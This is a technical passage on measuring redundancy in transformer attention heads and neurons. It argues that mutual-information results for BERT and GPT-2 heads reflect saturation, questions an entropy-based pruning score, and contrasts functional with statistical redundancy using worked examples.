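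In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of about 6.215 nats. This is ln 500, the highest entropy that 500 problems can produce. Any two heads, even unrelated ones, would have this mutual information if each head produced a different sequence for every problem, as in the earlier activation tables without repeated values.

The one triple for which Bouchaffra gives a value can be explained in the same way. The measure is the interaction information, with the sign that makes it negative for identical bits:

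$$H(X_1,X_2)+H(X_1,X_3)+H(X_2,X_3)-H(X_1)-H(X_2)-H(X_3)-H(X_1,X_2,X_3)$$

If two heads have the maximum entropy of ln 500, the third has a lower entropy h, and any two heads together identify the problem, then the joint entropies of the three pairs add 3 ln 500. The entropies of the single heads subtract 2 ln 500 + h, and the joint entropy of all three subtracts ln 500, which leaves −h. In the first layer of GPT-2, one head had a lower entropy than the others, and the lowest mutual information of any pair was about 5.4 nats, which would equal that head's entropy under saturation. The reported value for a triple that includes this head is −5.403. Saturation is therefore enough to explain this value, and its negative sign is not evidence that the heads duplicate one another.

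Bouchaffra also pruned GPT-2 by scoring each head as its entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with the other heads in the layer, and removing the lowest-scoring heads. Removing 20% of the heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better at pruning rates up to about 12%. The score adds mutual information instead of subtracting it, so a head that duplicates others would count as more important. If every pair of heads has the same mutual information, the score also ranks heads in the same order as their individual entropies. The pruning result may therefore show that heads with more varied attention patterns are more useful, but it isn't evidence about joint redundancy.

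### Functional and statistical redundancy

Measures such as T and linear redundancy are meant to detect statistical redundancy, which is a property of activations. Functional redundancy is a property of the network's behaviour. A group of neurons is functionally redundant if removing some of them changes the network's output little, but removing all of them changes it substantially. The six "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues identified were functionally redundant.

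Neurons can be functionally redundant without being statistically dependent. Suppose two neurons each independently add between 9 and 11 points to a model's score for the correct next word, and the model is almost certain of the word if the total is above 5. Their total correlation is zero. Deleting either one does no harm because the other still adds at least 9 points, but deleting both makes the model fail. No measure of dependence can detect this backup, because it comes from the neurons' average contributions, not from how they vary.

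Conversely, suppose the two neurons are exact copies that each add about 10 points, and the model needs 15. They are perfectly redundant statistically, but deleting either one breaks the model unless an engineer doubles the other's outgoing weights.

The result also depends on how one removes a neuron. In the first example, replacing both neurons' activations with their averages leaves about 20 points in place, so the model still works and the pair looks unimportant. Retraining after a deletion, as Clauw and colleagues did, instead tests whether the remaining neurons can learn to do the task.

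A substitution experiment would connect the two kinds of redundancy. A researcher would replace a neuron's activation on each input with the value predicted from the rest of the layer, instead of deleting the neuron. If the neuron has variance 1 and a linear redundancy of 0.99, the typical error is 0.1, and the next layer receives this error multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weights. A linear prediction is also easy to make permanent by adjusting the other neurons' outgoing weights, as with two exact copies.

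Non-linear redundancy is harder to use, because replacing a neuron with a non-linear prediction requires keeping the predictor. The one that Zollikofer and colleagues used for measurement had about 74,000 weights for a single feature. So even when a neuron is redundant, meaning that the rest of the layer determines its activation, replacing it with a predictor can make the network larger.
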